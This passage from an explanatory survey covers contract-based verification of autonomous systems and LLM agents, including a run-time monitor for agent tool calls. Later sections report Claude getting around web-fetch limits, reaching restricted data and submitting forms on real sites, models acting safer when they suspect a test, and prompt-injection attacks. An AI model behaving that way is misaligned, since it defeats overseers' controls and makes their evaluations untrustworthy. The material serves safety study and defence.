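The monitor doesn't measure the aircraft's position directly. It calculates the position only from the commands so far, which requires the aircraft to start at a known point and respond to every command exactly as the model predicts. The monitor also can't guarantee that the aircraft will complete its journey. For both versions of the network in the study, the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

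*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often the network's errors matter by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities measured on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight, the network reported "straight" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

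The result depends on the images. The network never reported right for any of the 2,101 images taken while the aircraft was pointing left, so the table gives this mistake a probability of zero. The network might make it at a different airport or when the sun is low. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the distribution of images never changes.

### ScenicProver: contracts with probabilities

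*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines measurements like these with proofs. Its main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. A radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network each measure the distance. A filter passes on the median of the three values, a controller decides whether to brake, and the brakes act on its decision.

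The engineer describes each component by its inputs from other components, its outputs to them, what it senses in the world and what actions it can take there. A component may contain ordinary code or a black box. The engineer writes each contract as formulas about how values change over time, and these formulas can refer to the true state of the simulated world. For example, the perception contract guarantees that the reported distance is always within 0.1 metres of the true distance.

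The engineer also writes a program in a language called Scenic that generates random scenes, with varying weather and a car of varying width in front. The tool simulates what happens in each scene. The probability of a contract is then the chance that a random run satisfies it:

P(C) = probability that, in a run from this distribution, A implies G

A chip contract, by contrast, has to hold in every possible run. ScenicProver settles for a lower bound p on the probability, with a stated confidence c. If c is 99.9%, the method that produced the bound gives too high a value at most once in a thousand uses. The bound can come from three kinds of evidence:

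- **Tests.** The tool simulates n random scenes and calculates p from the number that satisfy the contract. If all of them do, p is the solution of pⁿ = 1 − c.
- **Proofs.** The engineer supplies a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof is correct, p is 1 for any distribution.
- **Outside assumptions.** The engineer enters a value for p and c, based on a manufacturer's specification or on tests done elsewhere.

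The tool combines contracts on different components using p₁ + p₂ − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the lower bounds on the probability that each contract holds. This covers the worst case, in which the two components never fail in the same run. If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidences multiply. Combining proved contracts doesn't lower the bound, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but with tested contracts the failure probabilities add up. Ten components with a bound of 99% each give 90% for the system, and a hundred give no guarantee.

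Two contracts can also cover the same component under different conditions. If one applies in a share q of the scenes and the other in the rest, the combined bound is

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

Vin and colleagues use this to avoid unnecessary tests. They assume that the radar is accurate if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three measurements are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. A Lean proof confirms this without any information about the neural network. These scenes make up 35% of the distribution, so all the simulations can be used to test the other 65%.

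The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. In 53% of its scenes, both the satellite reception and the wind are within the limits that the sensors' and the drone's assumed guarantees require. Each method had eight hours for simulations:

| Example | Bound without the split | Bound with the split | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
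| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the braking system, 15 minutes with the split gave a better bound than eight hours without it. The proofs for the braking system took a long time to write by hand, but the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. The verification tool uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved, so a language model can't make its task easier by proving something else.

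The drone offers the fairer comparison because its baseline tested the complete drone, which passed all 1,752 simulations. With the split, the drone passed all 1,738 simulations in the difficult scenes, and the tool could count another 1,980 scenes that needed no simulation. The whole improvement comes from counting more scenes. The braking baseline tested the perception contract in all conditions and combined the result with an assumed 99% for the brakes, although the paper describes this baseline, too, as testing the whole system. It therefore counted every measurement error of more than 0.1 metres as a failure, even if the car would have stopped in time.

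The braking results also raise a doubt about the assumed sensor guarantees. Excluding simulations that the tool rejected, perception broke its contract in 197 of 3,643 difficult scenes, or 5.4%. If it never failed in easy scenes, the baseline tests across all scenes should have found failures in about 3.5% of them. They found 220 in 3,594, or 6.1%, a difference too large to be due to chance. Either one of the simulated sensors, radar or laser, sometimes breaks its guarantee in easy scenes, or the two sets of simulations differed in some other way. If a guarantee is false, the Lean proof is still valid, but it no longer justifies the higher bound.

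Neither example contains a real neural network. The simulated camera takes the true distance and adds a small random error, and the drone's position sensors work similarly. The examples therefore show how to combine evidence about perception, but not how reliable a real network is.

A high probability of success on each run is a much weaker guarantee than a proof when a system runs many times. The drone's bound applies to one flight. If each flight has a 99.81% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 independent flights all succeed is about 15%.

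### When the road differs from the tests

The braking bound applies to a car that meets the same mix of conditions as the Scenic program generates. Tests gave a bound of 93.34% for perception in difficult scenes, and the proof gives 100% in easy ones. With these values, the formula above shows how the bound for the car changes with the mix, after subtracting one percentage point for the brakes:

| Share of easy scenes | Bound for the whole car |
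|---|---|
| 35% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 93.0% |
| 0% | 92.3% |

The tool's figure of 94.59% is slightly lower because the tool works from a sample of scenes. An operator who knows the new share can correct for this kind of change. The proof also remains valid because it covers every easy scene, however often such scenes occur.

A change in the mix of weather within the difficult scenes is more dangerous. Suppose three-quarters of them had rain and a quarter had snow, and perception failed in 2% of the rainy scenes and 16% of the snowy ones. The average would be 5.5%, about what the tests found. In a region where all the difficult weather is snow, perception would fail in 16% of difficult scenes, and the bound of 93.34% would be false. If the program never generated fog, the failure rate in fog could be anything.

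In a contract, "the scenes come from the tested distribution" is an assumption about the environment, so checking a neighbouring component can't discharge it. A run-time monitor can't fully check it either. It can check facts about the current journey, such as whether it is raining or how wide the car in front is, but the distribution describes many journeys. One snowy day, for example, is consistent with almost any distribution of weather. Records from many cars could reveal that the distribution has changed, but only after those cars have driven with a bound that may be wrong.

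Zheng and colleagues recommend continually updating the safety argument with evidence from use. They note that a shift in the distribution may not make a system unsafe immediately, but can invalidate the tests used to set a monitor's threshold. Simulation also differs from reality, even when the mix of conditions is right. Vin and colleagues say their bounds hold for the simulated system and leave this difference to future work.

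### Shields for several agents

Some guarantees about a neural network don't depend on a distribution, because other software restricts what the network can do. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses. The agent can then explore the remaining actions freely, during training and afterwards.

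Shields are harder to design when several agents act at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both must forbid 1. But the team's reward may be highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If a contract commits agent 2 to always choosing 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1.

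In a larger example called Pressure Plate, two agents open doors by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through the doors to a goal. Until an agent reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has entered. Without a contract, the runner's shield must keep it away from the doors, since an agent might step off its plate at any time. The contract requires the other two agents to stay on their plates until an agent reaches the goal, and requires the runner to keep a way back.

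An earlier method put the agents in a fixed order and let each one rely only on promises from agents before it. Adalat and colleagues let every agent rely on all the others. A program certifies a proposed contract before training starts:

1. It checks that the agents' promises together imply the overall safety requirement.
2. It builds a model of the world together with a monitor for each promise, and discards every state in which a promise has been broken.
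3. In each remaining state, it looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of them leads to another remaining state. If there are no such sets, it discards the state.
4. It repeats step 3 until there is nothing more to discard.
5. It certifies the contract if the starting state remains. Each agent's shield then permits only the actions in that agent's set.

The circular argument is sound because the system starts in one of the remaining states and every permitted combination of actions keeps it in those states. By induction over time, it never reaches a state with a broken promise. The flaw in the separate AXI4 proofs can't arise here, because the program examines all agents' permitted actions together and the promises are safety properties.

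The proof doesn't depend on how the neural networks behave. An agent can rely on its neighbours' guarantees because their shields enforce them, whatever the neighbours have learned. An agent that chose at random among its permitted actions would be just as safe as a well-trained one, though it would receive less reward.

Step 2 builds the joint states of the world and all the monitors, so the certification does not avoid state explosion. The contracts do reduce communication between the agents, because each agent can follow its own shield without receiving information about the others' next actions.

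### The cost in computation and reward

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six small environments, each with two or three learning agents. A program generated candidate contracts and kept those that it could certify. The training times below are for an algorithm in which each agent learns separately, averaged over three runs:

| Environment | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | No shield | Ordinary shields | Contract shields |
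|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a line | 12,001 | 22 | 0.72 h | 0.77 h | 0.73 h |
| Routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | 0.81 h | – | 0.88 h |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 1.04 h | 1.06 h | 1.04 h |
| Gathering food together | 4,097 | 390 | 0.73 h | 0.81 h | 0.80 h |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | 0.81 h | 0.92 h | 0.85 h |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | 0.90 h | – | 0.96 h |

Contract shields added at most about 10% to the training time. But that figure excludes the time spent finding and certifying contracts, the steps where state explosion would appear in a larger environment.

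The dashes mark environments in which ordinary shields were impossible. On the grid, for example, one agent can block another's reserved route, and the owner of the route can do nothing to stop it. A shield for the owner alone therefore can't guarantee that the route stays clear. (Pressure Plate has the same difficulty, so its ordinary shields simply keep the runner away from the doors.)

Where ordinary shields were possible, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary ones. They earned nearly as much as a shielded learner that controls the whole team centrally and needs information that separate agents don't have.

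The agents can learn the best safe behaviour only if at least one certified contract permits it, so they can still lose reward if the collection of contracts is too limited. During training, a selection program tries each contract for several episodes and then favours those that earn the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, because the certificate covers an episode only if one contract applies throughout.

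### What a shield has to know

The certificate holds only if the model of the world is right. The model must include every state that could follow each combination of actions, but it doesn't need their probabilities. It must also correctly show whether each condition in the promises holds in each state. In Pressure Plate, one such condition is that the runner has a way back, which a program checks by tracing routes around walls and closed doors. While the system is running, each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

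All this is easy in a game, where the software knows every position exactly. A delivery robot would have to rely on cameras and a perception network. If that network reported that a closed door was open, the shield might let the robot go somewhere it could not get back from. With a shield, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network that chooses actions, but the shield still relies on the perception network. That network needs a perception contract, which engineers so far can only test.

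### One signal with two meanings

Two components can also fail together even though each satisfies its contract as its own team understands it, because the teams define a shared signal differently. Suppose a perception network labels the objects around a car, and a planner guarantees to brake for any pedestrian in the car's path. The people who prepared the training images labelled anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist, including people pushing one. The planner's designers expected "pedestrian" to cover everyone on foot, and wrote a different rule for cyclists, who usually move faster. When someone pushes a bicycle across the road, the network labels them a cyclist, as it was trained to do, and the planner applies the wrong rule.

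Zheng and colleagues warn that an error in turning perception into symbols can fit an interface's format and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. For instance, the list of objects that the planner receives may leave out a pedestrian or present an uncertain guess as a fact. A proof about the planner would then be correct for the scene described in the list, but not for the actual scene.

They propose that an interface should define its vocabulary, units and coordinates, how long a value is valid, how uncertain it is, and what happens when the network doesn't recognise something. A program can check some of this. For example, it can compare declared units and catch one component sending metres to another that expects feet. Definitions of words are much harder to check. An engineer can write down that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but the network learns its boundary between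 pedestrians and cyclists from training. Proving that the network follows the written definition on every image would again require a formula over pixels.

Chip designers can misunderstand each other too, as the faulty protocol between two clusters of the Core i7 shows. But RTL determines exactly when a block raises a signal such as *valid*, so once the designers agree on what the signal should mean, a model checker can compare the circuit with that definition. Zheng and colleagues list deciding whether different representations have the same meaning as a problem that still needs a theory. They hope that a new version of a network will need only local checks if it keeps the same interface contract. Yet retraining can move a network's boundary between pedestrians and cyclists while the labels, units and format stay the same.

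## Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent has a much broader job than telling pedestrians from cyclists, and nobody can write a specification for most of it. But an agent that works with software affects the world mainly by calling tools, such as programs that search a customer database or pay refunds. Each call consists of a tool's name and a list of values, so ordinary code can check it before the tool runs.

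Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a system that attaches contracts to the tool calls of a large language model (LLM) agent. The component is the agent, and its behaviour is the sequence of tool calls it makes in one session. The contract doesn't have to describe how the model reasons between calls.

### The refund contract

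Engineers build the contracts from yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has called a particular tool, whether it has done so a certain number of times, or whether a value is below a limit. Code evaluates each test from the recorded events without using a language model, and the engineers combine the tests with words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". An assumption may refer only to the agent's surroundings, which include users' messages, tool results and other agents' actions.

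A contract for refunds might be:

```
Assumption:  none
Guarantee:   the agent obtains an approval, and makes no refund before it
             every refund is at most $42
```

A run-time monitor follows the session and keeps each contract in one of three states. A contract is active as long as nobody has definitely broken it. It becomes failed if the agent breaks the guarantee beyond repair, and idle if the surroundings break the assumption beyond repair. Suppose a customer asks for $50 back:

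1. The agent proposes a refund of $50. There is no approval yet, so the monitor rejects the call before any money moves and returns a message that an approval must come first. It removes the rejected call from the record, so the contract stays active.
2. The agent obtains an approval.
3. The agent proposes $50 again. The order of the calls is now correct, but the amount is above $42, so the monitor rejects this call too.
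4. The agent proposes $42, and the refund goes through.

The requirement to obtain an approval is an "eventually" requirement, which no finite run of a chip can refute. But an agent's session ends, so the monitor can then check whether the requirement was met. Before then, the monitor can remind the agent of any outstanding requirements, but it can't make the agent meet them.

The $42 limit applies to each call, so an agent could still make two refunds of $40. Because ContrAgent can count calls, an engineer who thought of this could add a clause allowing only one refund per session.

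A chip contract lets a component do anything once its assumption fails, but ContrAgent's monitor can intervene. For example, if a contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and the service returns an invalid one, the monitor can withhold that result from the agent. ContrAgent also looks for contracts that contradict each other, such as one that allows at most five calls to a tool and another that requires more than seven.

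### How well the monitor worked

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
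| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompting and the second model also blocked many permitted tasks. With a weaker agent, the rules in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks because it was less capable, which a monitor can't change.

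The 98% may be favourable. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts on 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken the rules, the monitor caught about 75%. The contracts didn't cover the violations it missed, and the researchers found almost no errors in how the monitor read the calls.

Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page that the agent will read. ContrAgent blocked calls that sent something to a target, such as an email address, if the target came from a tool's result and did not belong to the task. In recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly interfered with 0.8% of legitimate work. However, the monitor took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which the operator of a real agent wouldn't have.

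Contracts can also reveal violations that are missed when only the final result is checked. On a benchmark that grades only the final state of a database, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area. When runs also had to follow the written policy, the figure was zero in every area. Most of the difference came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures for the three areas were 59%, 26% and 19%.

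### What the monitor cannot detect

The monitor checks the names, values and order of calls, but not what a text means. An agent could give a customer dangerous medical advice in a message that satisfies every clause. In the prompt-injection test, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's reply. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values.

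The monitor also loses track of information that the agent has reworded, because it compares values literally. It depends on the surrounding software to report every event correctly. If the monitor withholds a tool's result, that doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

ContrAgent checks each contract separately and leaves combining contracts for several agents to future work. It therefore uses the definition of a contract but not yet the proof rule that made contracts useful for chips. Like the guarantee from shields for robots, its guarantee covers the agent and the monitor together.

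### Three layers for a care robot

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of contracts in which each check guarantees what the next one assumes. It is a position paper with a worked example but no experiments.

In the example, a caregiver at a home for elderly people gives a robot its instructions. It should visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have drunk enough, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which goes through three layers of checks:

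| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | The plan does what the caregiver asked, goes only to authorised places and breaks no policy or ethical rule | Rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours or crosses a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Once sensor data is available | The robot acts only in conditions for which it has approval | Blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor |
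| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The robot hits nobody, limits the force of its arm and stops if something goes wrong | Waits when a resident enters the corridor |

The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request. The operational layer assumes that the plan meets the user layer's guarantee, and the functional layer assumes that the robot is in approved conditions and within the speed limit. Lower layers report problems back to higher ones. If someone has moved furniture in room 18 so that it blocks the delivery point, the functional layer sends a new obstacle map to the operational layer, and the user layer can then produce a new plan.

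The argument for three layers is about when information becomes available. The caregiver's instructions and the home's rules are enough to tell whether a plan respects rest periods. Whether room 15 is in use depends on sensor data, and whether the arm pushes too hard depends on movements that haven't happened yet. Bensalem and colleagues also require the check on intent to finish before the robot acts, since people often can't undo a physical action. They then consider each way of merging two layers:

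- **Intent and situation.** The merged check must either judge the situation without sensor data or let the robot start before anyone has approved the plan.
- **Situation and movement.** The verdict on the situation would change with every movement, so the controller would have no fixed assumption to rely on.
- **Intent and movement.** One component would have to do one job before the robot starts and another while it moves, so it would still contain two layers.

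This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Bensalem and colleagues count any single system that makes the checks at three different times as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries, so a working design could hardly be a counterexample. The case against merging situation and movement is also less convincing, because a room can become restricted while the robot is on its way, so the operational layer has to keep checking during the journey anyway. There is still good reason to make the boundaries visible, because engineers can then test and measure each layer separately.

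The user layer, which comes first in the chain, also has the most difficult guarantee, that the plan does what the caregiver wants and breaks no ethical rule. The online shop's planning service has a similar guarantee, which no program can check. Bensalem and colleagues list translating intentions and policies into checkable form as an open problem.

### Objections and open problems

Bensalem and colleagues see training safety into the model as a complement to checking it from outside, but they doubt that training can replace contracts where someone has to certify a system. They think guarantees should be exact where possible. But because the language model chooses its words partly at random and the robot's sensors are imperfect, they think a guarantee about the whole system has to be a probability.

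They also acknowledge that three checks take time, so they limit the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to wait for the results. A robot that blocked every action would satisfy all three safety contracts, and they have no theory of how to balance safety against usefulness.

Engineers have to estimate how often each layer keeps its guarantee. Standard estimation methods assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. Engineers also need new estimates for each new version of the language model.

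Conditions may also drift from those the engineers tested. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a contract in which a small breach of the assumption weakens the guarantee slightly instead of cancelling it. For a plan written in words, this requires measuring how far its meaning is from an acceptable one, and nobody has a suitable way to do that.

The last problem is that the architecture covers only one agent. In a system with several, one agent could mislead another through messages that contain no forbidden instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to an authorised person.

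### Contracts that allow for errors

Anyone writing a contract that uses probabilities has to decide which errors count. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints, such as never revealing personal data, from soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone. An agent may break a soft constraint briefly if it recovers.

Bhardwaj's definition uses three numbers. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of a given length if, whenever the contract's preconditions hold at the start:

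- with probability at least p, the agent meets every hard constraint at every step;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that the agent meets falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

For example, take ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two or more at once, it has three steps to get back to one or none. (Bensalem and colleagues describe δ as a statistical confidence level, which is a different idea.)

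Bhardwaj shows how much recovery can help. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability 99%, independently of the other steps. The chance that it complies throughout 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if 95% of violations are corrected in time, the chance that no violation goes uncorrected is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%

This works only for soft constraints. If the agent has sent a customer's data to a stranger, a correction three steps later doesn't help. To have a 99% chance of satisfying a hard constraint through 100 independent steps, the agent must have about a 99.99% chance of complying at each step.

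### Combining many guarantees

The same arithmetic applies to a system of many services that must all succeed. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the failure probabilities add up, as in ScenicProver's rule. If the failures are independent, the success probabilities multiply:

| Guarantee for each service | Number of services | Without assuming independence | With independence |
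|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 0% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 99% | 99.0% |

The system may still succeed despite the 0% figure, but the separate guarantees don't rule out that it always fails, because a different service could fail in each run. Combining exact proofs doesn't weaken the guarantee in this way, however many blocks a chip has.

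Very reliable services would solve the problem in principle, but showing that a service is that reliable takes a lot of testing. By ScenicProver's formula, showing with 99.9% confidence that a service is at least 99.99% reliable requires about 69,000 test runs without a failure, and each service needs its own set of runs.

Handoffs from one agent to the next can also fail. In Bhardwaj's example, five agents each keep their contracts with probability 95%, and each of the four handoffs works with probability 98%. If these events are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 71% of the time.

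Bensalem and colleagues use a third method, which needs no independence. They multiply the success rate of the first layer by the success rate of the second in cases where the first succeeded, and then by that of the third in cases where both earlier layers did. For the care robot, they use illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Adding the failures gives a bound of 77%, and assuming independence gives 79%. If the earlier checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the rates for the second and third layers might rise to 94% and 96%:

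0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 86%

The improvement depends on those last two figures, which nobody has measured. Another formula in the paper, which also uses the chance that two layers fail together, gives an upper bound, though Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. Its result is 83.0%, while their exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%.

### When copies of one model fail together

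Independence is a poor assumption for agents that run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this with two agents that used the same small Mistral model and worked one after the other on 6,000 tasks, such as calculating an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results.

The first agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90%.

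Some of this overlap arises because certain tasks are hard for any model. When the second agent used a model from another company, both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one did. The first agent's mistakes could also have caused some of the second's, but copies that worked separately still shared about 83% of their failures. Using a different model consistently reduced the overlap, but whether that model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

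Whether shared failures do harm depends on why there are two agents:

| Outcome | If failures were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38% | 60% |
| Both agents fail | 15% | 36% |

When two agents in a chain must both succeed, the chain succeeds more often if their failures fall in the same runs, because fewer runs then contain a failure. According to Bhardwaj's first paper, multiplying the probabilities would be too optimistic for agents that share a model. The second paper shows that, for chains, multiplying them is too pessimistic.

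Shared failures do harm when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose the shop's coding service makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of its work, and the review service misses 1% of such mistakes. Then 1 in every 10,000 pieces of code is dangerous and gets through. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses nine out of ten of these mistakes, 90 in every 10,000 do. The models in the experiment were small and failed often, so the overlap could be different for the best current models, but a shop that assumed independence would have no way of knowing how much its own services' failures overlap.

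Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a compromise between assuming independence and assuming the worst. They measure how often groups of agents succeed on the same task, then calculate the lowest success rate for the whole system that is consistent with those measurements. For four agents, measurements of single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 25%. Adding groups of three raised that minimum to 41%, while the actual rate was 53%.

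Such a guarantee holds only for the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the measurements. Taking those measurements also requires running the agents on the same tasks, which removes part of the benefit of checking them separately.

### Actions that the contract does not describe

A contract relies on the component affecting its neighbours only through the interface. This holds for a block in a chip's RTL, but an agent with web access can reach millions of systems through one tool, and no contract describes what all of them will do.

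Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached restricted data, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

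The fetching tool shows why such actions are hard to rule out by contract. Claude was allowed to use the tool, so a monitor that checked only the tool's name would have accepted the calls. A stricter contract could also restrict the values in each call, but an agent may find a value that satisfies the restriction but still defeats its purpose.

Removing the connection altogether, as Anthropic did for its evaluations, prevents such actions, but many agents need the web to do their jobs.

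### Behaviour that changes during tests

Contracts also rely on a component behaving in use as it did when checked. A proof about a circuit holds wherever the circuit runs, but the evidence about an agent comes from a sample of test sessions, and the agent may recognise that they are tests and behave differently.

The news site Upstox reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested. When the model suspected a test, it generally complied more with safety expectations, an effect Anthropic called moderate. Anthropic did not think this had caused it to miss important problems, partly because the company also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in real use.

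In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it left out the full results of one set of tests on an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests. The company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

An agent might break its contract in 5% of real sessions but never in a session that it recognises as a test. If it recognised every test, it would pass 10,000 out of 10,000. ScenicProver's formula would then give, with 99.9% confidence, a lower bound of 99.93% on how often the agent keeps its contract, although the true figure is 95%. More tests would push the bound even further above the true figure. If the agent recognised nine tests in ten, it would fail 0.5% of all tests, a tenth of its real failure rate.

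Ordinary distribution shift can also make a bound false for a component such as a car's camera, but the camera can't recognize a test and behave better because of it, as an agent might. Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't easily confirm that an agent hasn't recognized a test, since it may not mention its suspicion.

A run-time monitor avoids this problem because it checks what the agent does in real use. A $50 refund exceeds the $42 limit whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test. Engineers still have to rely on tests and human review of the results for guarantees that no program can check, such as the promise that a plan does what the caregiver wants.

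## Harm that appears only when services are combined

Even when monitors enforce every agent's contract, the agents may still do harm together. Suppose the online shop forbids sending customer data outside the company. One agent can read the customer records but can't send anything outside. Another can email anyone but can't read the records. Neither can leak the data alone, but together they can if the records agent is able to pass text to the email agent.

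Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. Spera concludes that checking each component separately is not enough to formally guarantee that the combined system is safe. On a broad reading, this conclusion would rule out assume-guarantee reasoning for agents.

### Three capabilities and one rule

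Spera describes a system by its capabilities and a set of rules. A capability is anything the system can do, such as searching for flights. Each rule lists capabilities that, once all are present, make others available. In an example about booking a trip to Paris, an agent can work out the best combination of prices once it has the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, but not with only two of them.

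The closure of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything the rules can add to it. A program computes it as follows:

1. Start with the capabilities the agent has.
2. Find every rule whose requirements are all in the set, and add what the rule provides.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.

The Paris agent starts with two of the 12 capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the user's profile, and reaches all 12 in five rounds. If the program keeps count of each rule's unmet requirements, the running time grows only in proportion to the total length of the rules.

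An agent counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Spera proves the theorem with only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together provide f.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | Yes |
| u₂ | u₂ | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

The example works only because the rule has more than one requirement. If every rule had just one, any route to f would be a chain starting from a single capability, and any agent with that capability could reach f alone.

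The paper also gives a test for larger groups. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one capability makes it safe. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include such a set. Given a list of all the minimally unsafe sets, a program can quickly check any new group, although the list may be very long.

Spera acknowledges that the basic fact was already familiar in logic and in the theory of concurrent systems, and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine separate privileges. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary checks are not enough. At least one of the paper's other theorems is false. It states that a capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one inside it, but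 u₂ adds only itself to an empty set and adds both itself and f to a set that contains u₁. The main theorem, which anyone can check by hand, doesn't depend on the false one.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera then looked for rules with several requirements in 900 step-by-step records of tasks that use more than one tool. At least one such joint dependency appeared in 383 of the records (42.6%). The share was 47.4% in the ToolBench benchmark, where an automatic rule identified the dependencies and two people checked a tenth of the records, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which supplies its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but did not yet have results.

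The figure shows that a model that links capabilities only in pairs leaves out something common, but not that harm is common. Most joint dependencies are just the reason for using several tools, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The count involved no forbidden capabilities, and Spera says it does not show that any safety incident occurred in a working product. Each trajectory also covers a single task, so the figure can't measure how often two separately approved agents each hold half of a dangerous combination.

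In another test, a simple planner started a step before all its requirements were ready in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies and realistic delays. This scheduling mistake could spoil a booking, but it isn't evidence that combined agents reach forbidden capabilities.

### The theorem as a contract

When Spera's method finds agent 1 safe, it computes what agent 1 can reach with no help from outside. The result is therefore a contract with an assumption that nobody has written down:

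```
Assumption:  nobody supplies u₂
Guarantee:   the system never reaches f
```

To conclude that the pair is safe, the basic rule needs two premises:

```
⟨nobody supplies u₂⟩  agent 1  ⟨the system never reaches f⟩    true
⟨true⟩                agent 2  ⟨nobody supplies u₂⟩            false
```

Agent 2 supplies u₂, so nobody can discharge the assumption. The check correctly fails, and the failed premise shows the cause. Swapping the agents' roles gives the same result. McMillan's circular rule doesn't help either, because both agents have their capabilities from the start, so the proof fails at the first tick. In the AXI4 deadlock, by contrast, both separate checks passed.

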